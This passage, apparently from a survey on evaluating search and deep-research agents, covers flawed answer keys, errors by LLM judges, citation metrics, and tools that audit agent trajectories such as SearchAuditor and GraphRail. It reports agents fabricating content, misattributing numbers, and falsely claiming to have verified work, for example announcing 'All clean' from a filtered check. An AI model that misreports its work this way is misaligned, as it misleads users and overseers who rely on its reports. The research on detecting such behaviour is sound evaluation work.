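Suppose the person who wrote the vaccination question had also missed Torvania, so that the gold set contained only Arlenia, Belmora and Cardova.

| Submitted list | F1 against the true list | F1 against the incomplete gold set |
|---|---|---|
| Arlenia, Belmora, Cardova, Torvania | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Arlenia, Belmora, Cardova | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The scores swap. The agent that found Torvania loses credit for it, and DeepSearchQA's judge would class its list as correct with an extraneous answer. More generally, if the true list has $N$ items and the gold set omits $h$ of them, a perfect answer scores

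$$F_1 = \frac{2(N-h)}{2N-h}$$

If a gold set omits one of ten correct items, an agent that returns all ten gets an F1 of about 0.95 but an exact-match score of zero. If one gold set in twenty had such an omission, a perfect agent would have a mean F1 of about 99.7% and an exact-match score of 95%.

Some well-known tests have errors in their reference answers. *Bathys* (2026), a project on search agents, reports misspelled reference answers in BrowseComp and a question with a second valid answer. The reference was Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fit the description. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that some answers in their source tests had gone out of date and that some answer sets had been incomplete from the start. They changed the answers to 6 of the 71 DeepSearchQA questions they kept. This figure isn't an error rate, because some changes may have followed from editing a year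 or threshold in the question, and they dropped other questions entirely.

*SALUS* (2026) reports a much higher rate of wrong reference answers in a different kind of task, where models turn questions into database queries. Of 200 reference answers chosen at random, 34% were wrong.

Language models now write some answer keys, and these tend to omit correct items. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, examined 43,227 scored items from a system in use and found about ten omissions in the keys for every wrong inclusion, though these counts rely on a model's judgment. When they planted errors in keys, models reviewing the keys detected wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions. A reviewer can check an item that is on the list, but noticing a missing one requires finding it, which is as hard as writing the key. The models in the controlled experiments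 mostly wrote their keys in one pass without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 became almost as good at listing items as at judging them when a simple rule defined the set.

Reviewing the extra items that agents submit can reveal correct items missing from the answer key. In *MExAS*, a model reviewed 1,000 supposed false positives and judged more than half of them correct. This method only recovers items that some agent has found, so it favors the agents whose extras were reviewed.

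Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues went further by having one agent search for rival answers and missing members, another check the evidence it found, and a person review the result. When they couldn't establish whether a candidate belonged, they left it undecided and rejected the question unless they could resolve the doubt. Even so, they acknowledge that they could guarantee a complete set only by reading all 553 million documents.

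### How often judges err

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies judges whose own knowledge overrides the reference answer. It writes the judge's task as $v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$, where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference answer, $c$ the candidate answer and $v$ the verdict. A judge that always follows the reference will reproduce every error in the reference answers, while one that relies on its own memory may correct some errors and add others.

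Three papers measured how often judges disagree with a more reliable check. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a judge's grades with those from exact rules on exam questions that have whole-number answers. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compared a judge's grades with people's on 50 answers from web agents, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) did the same for questions about statutes.

| Answers | Agreement | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
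|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers (*KCSAT-ML*) | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Web research (*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*) | 96.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 88.3% | 0.9% | 10.8% |

(The last two columns are percentages of all answers.)

The 96% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because 43 of the 50 answers were wrong and the judge rejected 42 of those. It also rejected one of the seven that people considered correct, but seven answers are too few to give a precise error rate for correct answers. The judge's item-by-item F1 differed from the human score by an average of 0.075 per answer, but the two means differed by only 0.02, so a test's average may be fairly accurate even when individual scores aren't.

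On the legal questions, people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge tended to reject answers that were right but less specific than the reference. A judge that is equally strict about lists would count a correct but vaguely named item as two errors, an extra and an omission.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) points out that the accuracy scores for BrowseComp-Plus depend on a single judge, GPT-4o. The retrieval scores compare the IDs of retrieved documents with a human-marked list, so the judge can't affect them.

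A few grading errors can change the conclusions of a small test. Sánchez gave agents from six laboratories 41 questions, both with only the relevant documents and with many others mixed in. The extra documents clearly lowered accuracy for four of the six agents. After Sánchez removed two questions that conflicted with their source documents, the drop remained clear for only two agents. For a third question, the gold answer required a detail that the question did not ask for. Only 12 of 36 attempts passed, all by three agents that included the detail anyway.

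Grading errors also distorted a finding about overconfidence. With the extra documents, the agents stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of the answers graded wrong. In a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%, because some of those confident answers were right.

### Whether the citations support the claims

Citation precision is the share of cited sources that support the claims they accompany. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, calculate it from documents, with an LLM judge deciding which ones count as supporting:

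$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{cited documents that support their claims}}{\text{cited documents}}$$

Suppose the agent in the vaccination example had cited one page for each of its five countries. The pages for Arlenia, Belmora and Cardova support their inclusion. Dorrin's page gives 81% for 2023, which rules that country out, and Fenmark's page gives only its population. Citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the agent deleted the citation for Fenmark, precision would rise to 75%, although Fenmark would still be on the list without evidence.

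Graders therefore also need citation recall, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of claims that their cited sources support. In the example, citation recall is 60% with or without the Fenmark citation. Neither measure would show that Torvania is missing.

Hirsch and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of unsupported sentence. Their method compares each sentence with the text that the agent had when it wrote it:

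- If no passages in that text fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination.
- If only passages without a citation complete the support, the sentence relies on uncited material.
- If cited passages support the sentence but the agent gave no citation, the sentence is uncited.
- If the agent gave citations but they don't cover all the support needed, the citations are insufficient.

About 31% of the errors that the main agent of NVIDIA's AI-Q introduced into final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. So when a link doesn't support a sentence, the agent didn't necessarily make the sentence up. The split is approximate because the automated labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

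An answer can be well supported and still address the wrong question. Wen and colleagues removed details such as dates or technical terms from research questions and graded the answers against the original versions. The answers covered fewer of the points the full question called for, but citation precision did not change significantly.

### Invented facts and misplaced ones

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a team at the electronics company OPPO examined about 1,000 reports by research agents. They built FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items, and DEFT, a classification of failures into 14 types. Five language models proposed categories from failed runs, and human experts refined the categories over several rounds.

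The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", in which agents produced professional-sounding terms, methods or references without factual support. It accounted for 18.95% of failures. Another 16.30% came from not gathering enough outside information, and 8.72% from not cross-checking important or conflicting information. These are percentages of failures, not of reports. Among the systems tested, which date from 2025, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy, at 66%.

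*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) also found that the Step Deep Research framework tended to make up data to complete a required structure when it lacked evidence. Another framework, Open Deep Research, more often drifted from its goal.

The word "fabrication" implies that the agent invented the content, and "strategic" implies that it had a motive, but a report alone can't establish either. People and a model agreed well when they sorted the failures in the OPPO team's study into three broad groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation). That agreement doesn't validate the figure for fabrication, because fabrication is only one type of failure within one of those groups.

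Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested the assumption directly, using papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. These agents had to run code as well as read, but they left all their result files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. That share is 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample.

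Agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, a baseline's result as the new method's, and a single run's result as an average over several. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a quantum circuit grew, but in the files 1.57 was the duration of a step in seconds. For the remaining six numbers, the annotators found no supporting entry in the files, though an agent could have calculated some of them without saving the result.

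#### Why finding the number is not enough

A simple automated check looks for each reported number in the agent's files. It works only if most errors are made-up numbers, and here it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. It would also accept Dorrin's 2022 figure in the vaccination example.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares contexts. Let $C$ be the set of words around a number in the paper, and $E$ the set of words in the label, line and file name of a matching entry. The score is

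$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The score is high when the entry's label shares many words with the sentence, and it falls when either contains many words the other lacks. To be certified, a number must score at least 0.12 and beat ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the last digits changed. The decoys are meant to stop a chance match from passing in a file full of similar numbers.

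In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result. Human annotators also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
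| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | 95% | 36% |
| Context and decoy checker | 49% | 13% |

The model accepted 19 unsupported numbers, all of them real values attributed to the wrong source. It missed two in five of these misattributions but rejected all six numbers that had no supporting entry.

The checker accepts fewer unsupported numbers but fails to certify half of the supported ones, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error. Using both methods worked best. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported.

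The choice of judge also mattered here. When the researchers regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and harness, twice as many passed the integrity test, but the agents' developers ranked in the same order.

### Claims of having checked

A final answer may also describe the agent's own work. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* reports a case from the OPPO study in which a system listed 24 references and claimed to have verified every one. Several of the links were dead, and others led to reviews instead of the original research.

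Readers are likely to trust a list more if the agent claims to have checked it, so graders should test that claim too. If an agent claims to have verified 24 references, a script can count from the log how many of the 24 pages the agent opened. The claim is false if the agent opened fewer than 24, but opening them all doesn't prove it, because the harness may have cut the relevant passage or the agent may have misread it.

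The best figures on such claims come from software development rather than retrieval. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

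To see what these claims look like, they analyzed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and another 6% misreported the outcome of a check. These shares may not hold for unfaithful claims in general, since users can only challenge the ones they notice.

Often the agent had run a real check but claimed more than it showed:

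- One agent filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to the line reporting that it had checked 236 files, then announced "All clean." A later run found a formatting error, and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.
- Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start without hanging. With the real services, it hung.
- A third reported that a new version was live and healthy, but the health result belonged to the older version.

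A retrieval agent makes the same kind of error if it confirms three of the five countries on a list and then reports that it has verified the list. A grader that only looks for evidence that the agent checked something would pass this claim too.

Yang and colleagues also used the patterns they had found to build a detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given the same records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Telling a grader what to look for evidently helps, at least for coding reports. Both versions needed the record because a grader can't tell from the report alone whether a statement like "All clean" is true.

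### What the final answer cannot show

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent found it by searching. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues asked their questions without giving the model any tools, GPT-6.1 Sol still got 70.4% of the DeepSearchQA lists exactly right, compared with 90.1% when it could search. The model may have guessed some of those answers and remembered or soundly inferred others, but they all count the same in the score.

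Even with search, Sol retrieved documents that supported, on average, only 75.7% of the reasoning steps behind a DeepSearchQA answer, so a correct answer can rest on steps that nothing in the run supports. An agent that remembers the answers to a public test may not be able to answer new questions, such as one about next year's vaccination figures.

A wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong either. Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions across all four tests when it searched. When the researchers put the supporting documents directly into the prompt, it answered 32 of those 34 correctly. Sol could evidently use the evidence once it had all of it, but the scores don't show whether it had failed to find the documents when searching or had found them and misread them.

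Good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer. On questions that require a calculation over a set of items, Qwen 3.5 9B retrieved support for more of the steps than Sol did (85.8% versus 79.7%) but answered far fewer questions correctly (57.4% versus 94.1%). To find out where Qwen went wrong, a grader has to read what it did after retrieving the documents.

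## Auditing the record of a search to find the first error

An auditor, either a person or a model, reads the record of a finished run to find the earliest step that made the failure likely, then names the cause and proposes a repair. The PHREEQC researchers could do much of this without a judge because they could rerun every simulation. Web pages and search rankings change, so an auditor of a web search must usually rely on the record alone.

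### Which step to blame

Liang and colleagues give the auditor the question $q$, the agent's wrong answer $\hat{a}$ and the trajectory $\tau$, and ask for three outputs:

$$\mathcal{A}(q, \hat{a}, \tau) = (\hat{k}, \hat{c}, \hat{r})$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the critical step, $\hat{c}$ is its root cause, and $\hat{r}$ is an instruction for repairing the run. The auditor is given the fact that the run failed but not the correct answer, and it can't search the web. With the answer or web access, it could solve the question itself and then mark whichever step disagreed with its solution as critical.

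The critical step is the earliest decision that establishes the failure. Correcting it would make the right answer reachable again, provided the agent searched competently from there. The critical step must be one of the model's own messages, such as the one containing a bad query or, if the query was reasonable, the one that misreads the results. A search that finds nothing useful isn't an error in itself, because good researchers also follow leads that go nowhere.

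Other definitions are possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error's origin, the first deviation that led to the failure, from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. A list search that ends too early fails in the same way. The agent in the vaccination example could have requested row 21 at any point before it answered.

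### A benchmark of 1,243 failed searches

To test auditors, Liang and colleagues built SearchAuditBench from the runs of eight open-weight models, chosen because their reasoning could be read. Four were large general models (GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B), and four were smaller and trained for research. All eight used the same harness, with one tool for searching and one for reading pages. The questions came from five tests: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSearchQA, Seal-0 and xBench-DeepSearch.

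Of 3,500 runs, 3,288 ended with an answer that a judge could grade, and the judge marked 1,674 of those wrong. The annotators then discarded 431 runs for one of five reasons:

- The answer was acceptable after all.
- The question or its reference answer was faulty.
- Part of the record was missing.
- The decisive evidence never entered the record, and the environment was to blame, for example because every relevant page was unreachable.
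- Several independent errors mattered about equally, so no single step came first.

The remaining 1,243 runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, about three quarters of it tool output.

The last reason probably excludes many failed list searches. The vaccination run would not have qualified, because the agent made separate errors on Dorrin, Fenmark and Torvania. The benchmark includes only those DeepSearchQA failures that an annotator could trace to one decision.

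Four members of the research team labeled the runs, with only one annotator per run. Claude Opus 4.6 first suggested where the error might be, and the annotator then checked, moved or rejected the suggestion. There is therefore no way to tell how often a second annotator would have chosen the same step.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that people often disagree about which step to label. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), students labeled long failed runs, mostly from tasks other than research, such as coding and travel planning. Among 310 pairs of labels for the same run, 40.3% matched exactly and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. The best automated auditor matched the final label exactly in 24.1% of runs. Annotators agreed more in *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

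Liang and colleagues allow for some ambiguity by marking a span of acceptable steps around each critical step. These spans average 4.3 messages, which would cover small disagreements but not gaps of 20 steps.

### Six root causes

Each run has one root cause, the earliest and most direct one.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of failures | Median position in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Compared, dropped or updated its candidate answers badly | 27.2% | 50% |
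| Search coverage gap | Never looked for or opened the evidence it needed | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer despite seeing that it broke a condition | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | Relied on a source without checking its quality or its original text | 16.5% | 59% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a relevant fact to the wrong person, date, role or thing | 11.3% | 62% |
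| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, and none of the other causes fits | 3.0% | 100% |

In one case of constraint neglect, a trick question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any positive cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. The agent first noted that the famous number 1729 is such a sum in two ways but isn't itself a cube. After its searches found no example, it reasoned that quizzes often use "cube number" loosely and that 1729 was probably the expected answer. The annotator placed the error at this step, message 24 of 43, rather than at the final answer.

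In a case of unverified source reliance, the agent had to identify a person from details in news articles. One search result came from a crossword site, and its preview text described the person as a South Sudanese economist. In its second message, the agent decided to treat this as a clue and search for economists from South Sudan. It never found the right person in the 32 messages that followed.

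### Missing evidence and mishandled evidence

Only 22.8% of the failures began because the agent never looked for the evidence it needed. In 25.0% of all failures, the agent had retrieved text containing the correct answer word for word, and in 83% of those cases it had done so by the critical step. The agent had retrieved the answer in 35.6% of failures from candidate mismanagement, compared with 12.4% of those from search coverage gaps.

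Liang and colleagues conclude that these agents have more trouble using evidence than finding it. The figures support a narrower claim, because the root cause of a failure is defined as the first mistake, whatever evidence was missing at the end. The crossword case, for example, counts as unverified source reliance, but that mistake also kept the agent from finding the right person. In three quarters of the failures, the correct answer never appeared word for word in the retrieved text, although it may sometimes have appeared in other words. In many runs, then, a bad decision probably led to the missing evidence.

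The discarded runs also make these shares uncertain. Annotators kept only failures they could explain from the record, and they don't report how many runs they dropped for each reason. Coverage gaps would make up 43% of the runs marked wrong if all 431 discarded runs were coverage gaps, and 17% if none were. The true share could therefore be well above 22.8%, but coverage gaps would still be a minority. These bounds exclude the 212 runs that never produced a gradable answer.

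After the decisive error, the agents made another 16.7 tool calls on average. This later work accounted for 45.4% of all tool calls and 47.1% of generated tokens. An auditor that caught the error as it happened could save much of this effort, but it would have a harder job than the auditors in this study, which were given complete runs already known to have failed.

Of the critical steps, 45.9% fell in the last third of the run. The errors that started chains came earlier in two of the DeepHalluBench agents, though the two projects define an error differently.

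#### Why agents that search more fail differently

The median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across the eight agents. Agents that made more calls tended to have a smaller share of failures caused by coverage gaps (correlation −0.88). That share was 29% to 33% for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. Candidate mismanagement and constraint neglect together caused more than half of the failures among the agents that searched most.

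Part of the explanation is that running more searches makes an agent more likely to find the evidence it needs, but also leaves it with more candidates and more facts about each. It then has to compare the candidates over a longer history, with more chances to drop the right one or forget a condition.

But the shares would shift even if the agent handled its candidates no worse than before. Suppose an agent fails 100 questions, 32 because of coverage gaps and 68 for other reasons. If further searching fixes half of the coverage gaps and changes nothing else, 84 failures remain. Coverage gaps now account for 19% of them, and the same 68 other failures account for 81%, up from 68%.

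Liang and colleagues write that more exploration moves failures to later stages instead of removing them. Their collection can't establish this because it contains only failures and so doesn't show how many questions each agent got right. The agents also differed in much more than the number of searches. A better test would run one model with several limits on the number of searches and count its failures of each kind under each limit.

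### How well models audit a search

The simplest auditor reads the whole trajectory once and gives a diagnosis. Others go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve it to locate the error. AgentRx, an earlier system, first looks for rule violations and then has a model judge them.

Liang and colleagues' SearchAuditor runs three audits of the same trajectory in parallel. One reads it without a set procedure. Another starts from the conditions in the question and traces each unmet one back to the decision responsible. The third drafts a minimal plan for answering the question and follows the run forward until it departs from that plan. An adjudicator compares the three reports with the original messages and picks a step and a cause. It can accept one report over the other two if the evidence supports it. A final stage writes the repair.

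| Auditor (using GPT-5.5) | Exact step | Step within the span | Right cause | Right span and cause | Passed end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 38.3% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 45.5% | 46.9% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 39.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| AgentRx | 36.9% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 38.1% | 32.3% |

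To pass end to end, an auditor had to name a step within the span, identify the right cause, and propose a repair that met all of the annotator's requirements for that run. SearchAuditor diagnosed 38.1% of the runs correctly, and 84.8% of its repairs for those runs passed, so it passed 32.3% of all runs end to end. Diagnosis was the harder part. With the other two models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, SearchAuditor passed 24.6% and 18.9% end to end. A language model graded the repairs, and its grades matched a person's in 82.5% of 200 cases.

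Scores for finding the right step mean little without a comparison to guessing. On the datasets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always choosing the last step is right between 67% and 96% of the time. On SearchAuditBench, always choosing the final answer would match the annotators' critical step in only 16.9% of runs, and always naming candidate mismanagement would give the right cause in 27.2%. The auditors using GPT-5.5 clearly beat both rules, but it is uncertain how close they come to the level of agreement between two people.

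SearchAuditor gets better results but uses more time and tokens. With GPT-5.5, it took 214 seconds per run and read about 276,000 tokens, compared with 39 seconds and 69,000 tokens for a single reading.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

If an auditor has found the real error, correcting it should help the agent succeed. Liang and colleagues tested this on the 335 recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, which they had not used to build the benchmark. They cut off each failed run from two agents at the step the auditor blamed, added the auditor's repair as a user message, and let the agent continue.

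| What the agent received | Kimi-K2.6, failures fixed | Quest-35B, failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh start, no advice | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| A general hint at the step SearchAuditor blamed | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Repair from a single reading | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Repair from AgentRx | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Repair from SearchAuditor | 17.4% | 10.3% |

(213 failed runs for Kimi-K2.6 and 300 for Quest-35B.)

SearchAuditor's repairs fixed 37 of Kimi-K2.6's failed runs, while starting over fixed 20. The general hint to reconsider carefully, given at the same step as the repair, did worse than starting over. Liang and colleagues suggest that a resumed run keeps the reasoning that led it astray, while a new run starts without it. Resuming a run with a vague or mistaken diagnosis can therefore be less effective than starting over.

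The quality of the diagnosis seems to affect how well the repairs work. GPT-5.5 wrote the repairs and may have passed on knowledge that the agents lacked, but it also wrote the repairs based on a single reading, and those fixed only 4.2% of Kimi-K2.6's failures.

With SearchAuditor's repairs, Kimi-K2.6's overall accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. The researchers repaired only runs they knew had failed, so a user without an answer key couldn't expect the same gain. That user would have to audit correct runs too, and a repair could spoil some of them.

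*CausalFlow* (2026) uses reruns to check individual diagnoses. It counts a blamed step as a confirmed cause if at least one proposed change to it turns the failure into a success. It confirmed 68% of blamed steps on SealQA Hard and 78% on MedBrowse. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the change, as 9.4% of Kimi-K2.6's failures did.

### Ungrounded steps behind correct answers

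Runs that end in a correct answer can also contain errors. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* reports labels for runs by Search-R1, a 2025 search agent, on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. People labeled 500 runs per set, starting from labels a language model had suggested.

| First column of each pair: all runs. Second: correct answers only | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, correct | 2Wiki, all | 2Wiki, correct | MuSiQue, all | MuSiQue, correct |
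|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 45.2% | 80.4% | 17.4% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 56.3% |
| Bad reasoning, right document available | 6.8% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Bad reasoning from an irrelevant document | 14.8% | 4.3% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| Claim made with no evidence | 13.0% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Repeated failed queries | 3.0% | 0.4% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
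| Question split into the wrong steps | 5.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Garbled output | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Nearly right, but gave the wrong final answer | 9.2% | n/a | 5.6% | n/a | 6.6% | n/a |

Of the agent's correct answers, 80.4% on HotpotQA, 44.9% on 2Wiki and 56.3% on MuSiQue came from runs without an error. The MuSiQue figure is imprecise because the agent answered only about 56 of those questions correctly. On 2Wiki, more than half of the correct answers were based on an irrelevant document or no evidence. The model may have known some of these answers from training.

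Stronger agents have the same problem. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments with a single purpose, such as searching or comparing candidates, and experts marked the segments that contained a harmful error. The experts found at least one such segment in 97.3% of the failed runs and in 36.9% of the successful ones.

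In one successful run, the agent had to find an essay whose author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A sub-agent reported that a historian matched, but the record contained no searches by the sub-agent, and several of the talks the sub-agent listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and added that it had confirmed the other conditions. Its final answer gave the correct title and repeated that everything had been independently verified.

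Errors were rare in retrieval segments (2.9%) and common in those where the agent made a decision (60.5%) or wrote its final answer (51.8%). Part of this gap comes from the labeling rules. A failed search or a tentative guess didn't count as an error, so most mistakes could count only once the agent had committed to them. On a test set of 1,000 runs, the best auditor that Wang and colleagues tried identified the first error only 24.1% of the time.

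### How GraphRail compares question, documents and reasoning

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* proposes GraphRail, a method for finding such steps without asking a model to judge them. A small language model turns the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's reasoning into short statements of the form (subject, relation, object). Fixed rules then compare the three sets to check whether the documents contain what the question requires, whether the reasoning addresses it, and whether the reasoning agrees with the documents.

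For a question about where a film's director was born, the required statements would be (film, director, X) and (X, place of birth, Y). X and Y are unknowns that the search has to fill in. To find a match for a requirement $q_i$, GraphRail compares its known parts with those of a candidate statement $c$ and scores the match by the weakest part:

$$A(q_i, c) = \min_{f} s_f(q_i, c)$$

Here $s_f$ is the similarity of one part, such as the relation. GraphRail accepts the best match if its score is at least 0.60. Because the score is the minimum, a perfect match on the person's name can't make up for a different relation, such as place of death.

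GraphRail then assigns each requirement one of six states. The examples concern the director's birthplace, which is Prague according to any page that gives it.

| State | In the documents | In the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Prague | Vienna |
| Unsupported | No birthplace | Vienna |
| Grounded | Prague | Prague |
| Unused | Prague | No mention of the birthplace |
| Open | No birthplace | A note that the agent still needs it |
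| Missing | No birthplace | No mention of the birthplace |

A further check covers specific claims in the reasoning that the question didn't ask about. In the vaccination example, it should catch the agent's assumption that Fenmark's rate is above 85%, because no document supports that.

When GraphRail audits a finished run, it compares each step only with documents the agent had already retrieved, so evidence found later can't justify an earlier guess. It flags the run if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if a requirement is missing at the end. It doesn't use the correct answer. GraphRail keeps only the best match for each requirement, which suits questions with one answer, but it doesn't check that a list contains every qualifying item.

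### High recall, high precision and false alarms

GraphRail flagged a much larger share of the faulty runs (recall) than GPT-4.1-mini did as a judge, but a larger share of the judge's flags were correct (precision).

| Search-R1 runs on | Runs with an error | GraphRail precision | GraphRail recall | Judge precision | Judge recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.8% | 58.1% | 96.0% | 82.8% | 56.2% |
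| 2Wiki | 82.6% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 62.2% |
| MuSiQue | 93.8% | 94.3% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

(GraphRail with its 4-billion-parameter model.)

The judge missed about four in ten faulty runs, and the pattern was similar for two other agents, ReSearch and ReAct. But recall can be high simply because a detector flags nearly everything. Rearranging the earlier precision formula for rare targets gives the share $f$ of sound runs that a detector flags by mistake, where $e$ is the share of runs with an error, $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall:

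$$f = \frac{e\,R\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-e)}$$

On HotpotQA, GraphRail flagged 96% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged about 84% of the sound ones, compared with about 14% for the judge. The estimates for sound runs assume that both tables count the same runs as faulty. On 2Wiki, GraphRail flagged about 62% of the sound runs, compared with 9% for the judge.

This is hard to see in the paper's preferred score, $F_6$, because it weights recall far more heavily than precision. GraphRail scored 94.3 on HotpotQA, but a program that flagged every run without reading it would score 97.8. The comparison also tests only whether a run contains an error, so it doesn't show how often GraphRail points to the right step.

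Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows the same problem with planted errors. The test used runs from a simulated customer-service desk, each with a clean version and versions containing one fault. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, and a judge that saw only the request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of them. It could not have detected any of these faults, because it received exactly the same text for the clean versions. It flagged those just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself, catching only 18% of the promises the agent had invented there. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of clean runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. For the HotpotQA runs, this gives roughly 12 points for GraphRail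 and 42 for the judge.

High recall matters more than avoiding false alarms when a missed error would do serious harm and a second check takes little effort. For example, a first auditor might screen answers for a medical review, and a stronger one might reread everything flagged. High precision matters more when a person has to read each flagged run, or when the system changes flagged answers automatically.

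Rare errors lower a detector's precision, just as rare targets do in a list search. If 100 of 1,000 runs contained an error, GraphRail would catch 96 of them and raise about 755 false alarms, based on its HotpotQA rates. The GPT-4.1-mini judge would catch 56 and raise about 128 false alarms. A reviewer using GraphRail would still have to read 851 of the 1,000 runs. GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, so a newer judge may miss fewer errors.

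An audit based on the structure of the evidence can also miss a wrong answer. Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which their graph-based score disagreed with the result. In 68, the score was high but the answer was wrong, and one common pattern was a well-organized search built around the wrong candidate. The other 32 runs had correct answers but low scores, because the agent searched without focus or relied on remembered facts it never checked.

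#### Feedback while the agent is still searching

GraphRail can also run during a search. After each step, it adds a fixed message based on the state of each requirement. If evidence is missing, the message is that the agent needs more. If the agent has ignored relevant evidence, the message is to use it. If a claim is unsupported or in conflict, the message is to reconsider it.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
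|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.6% to 57.4% | 38.8% to 45.8% | 11.2% to 14.6% |
| ReSearch | 56.4% to 59.6% | 49.4% to 53.6% | 19.4% to 17.6% |
| ReAct | 42.0% to 39.0% | 42.8% to 39.8% | 7.6% to 10.0% |

(Exact-match accuracy without and with feedback, on 500 questions per set.)

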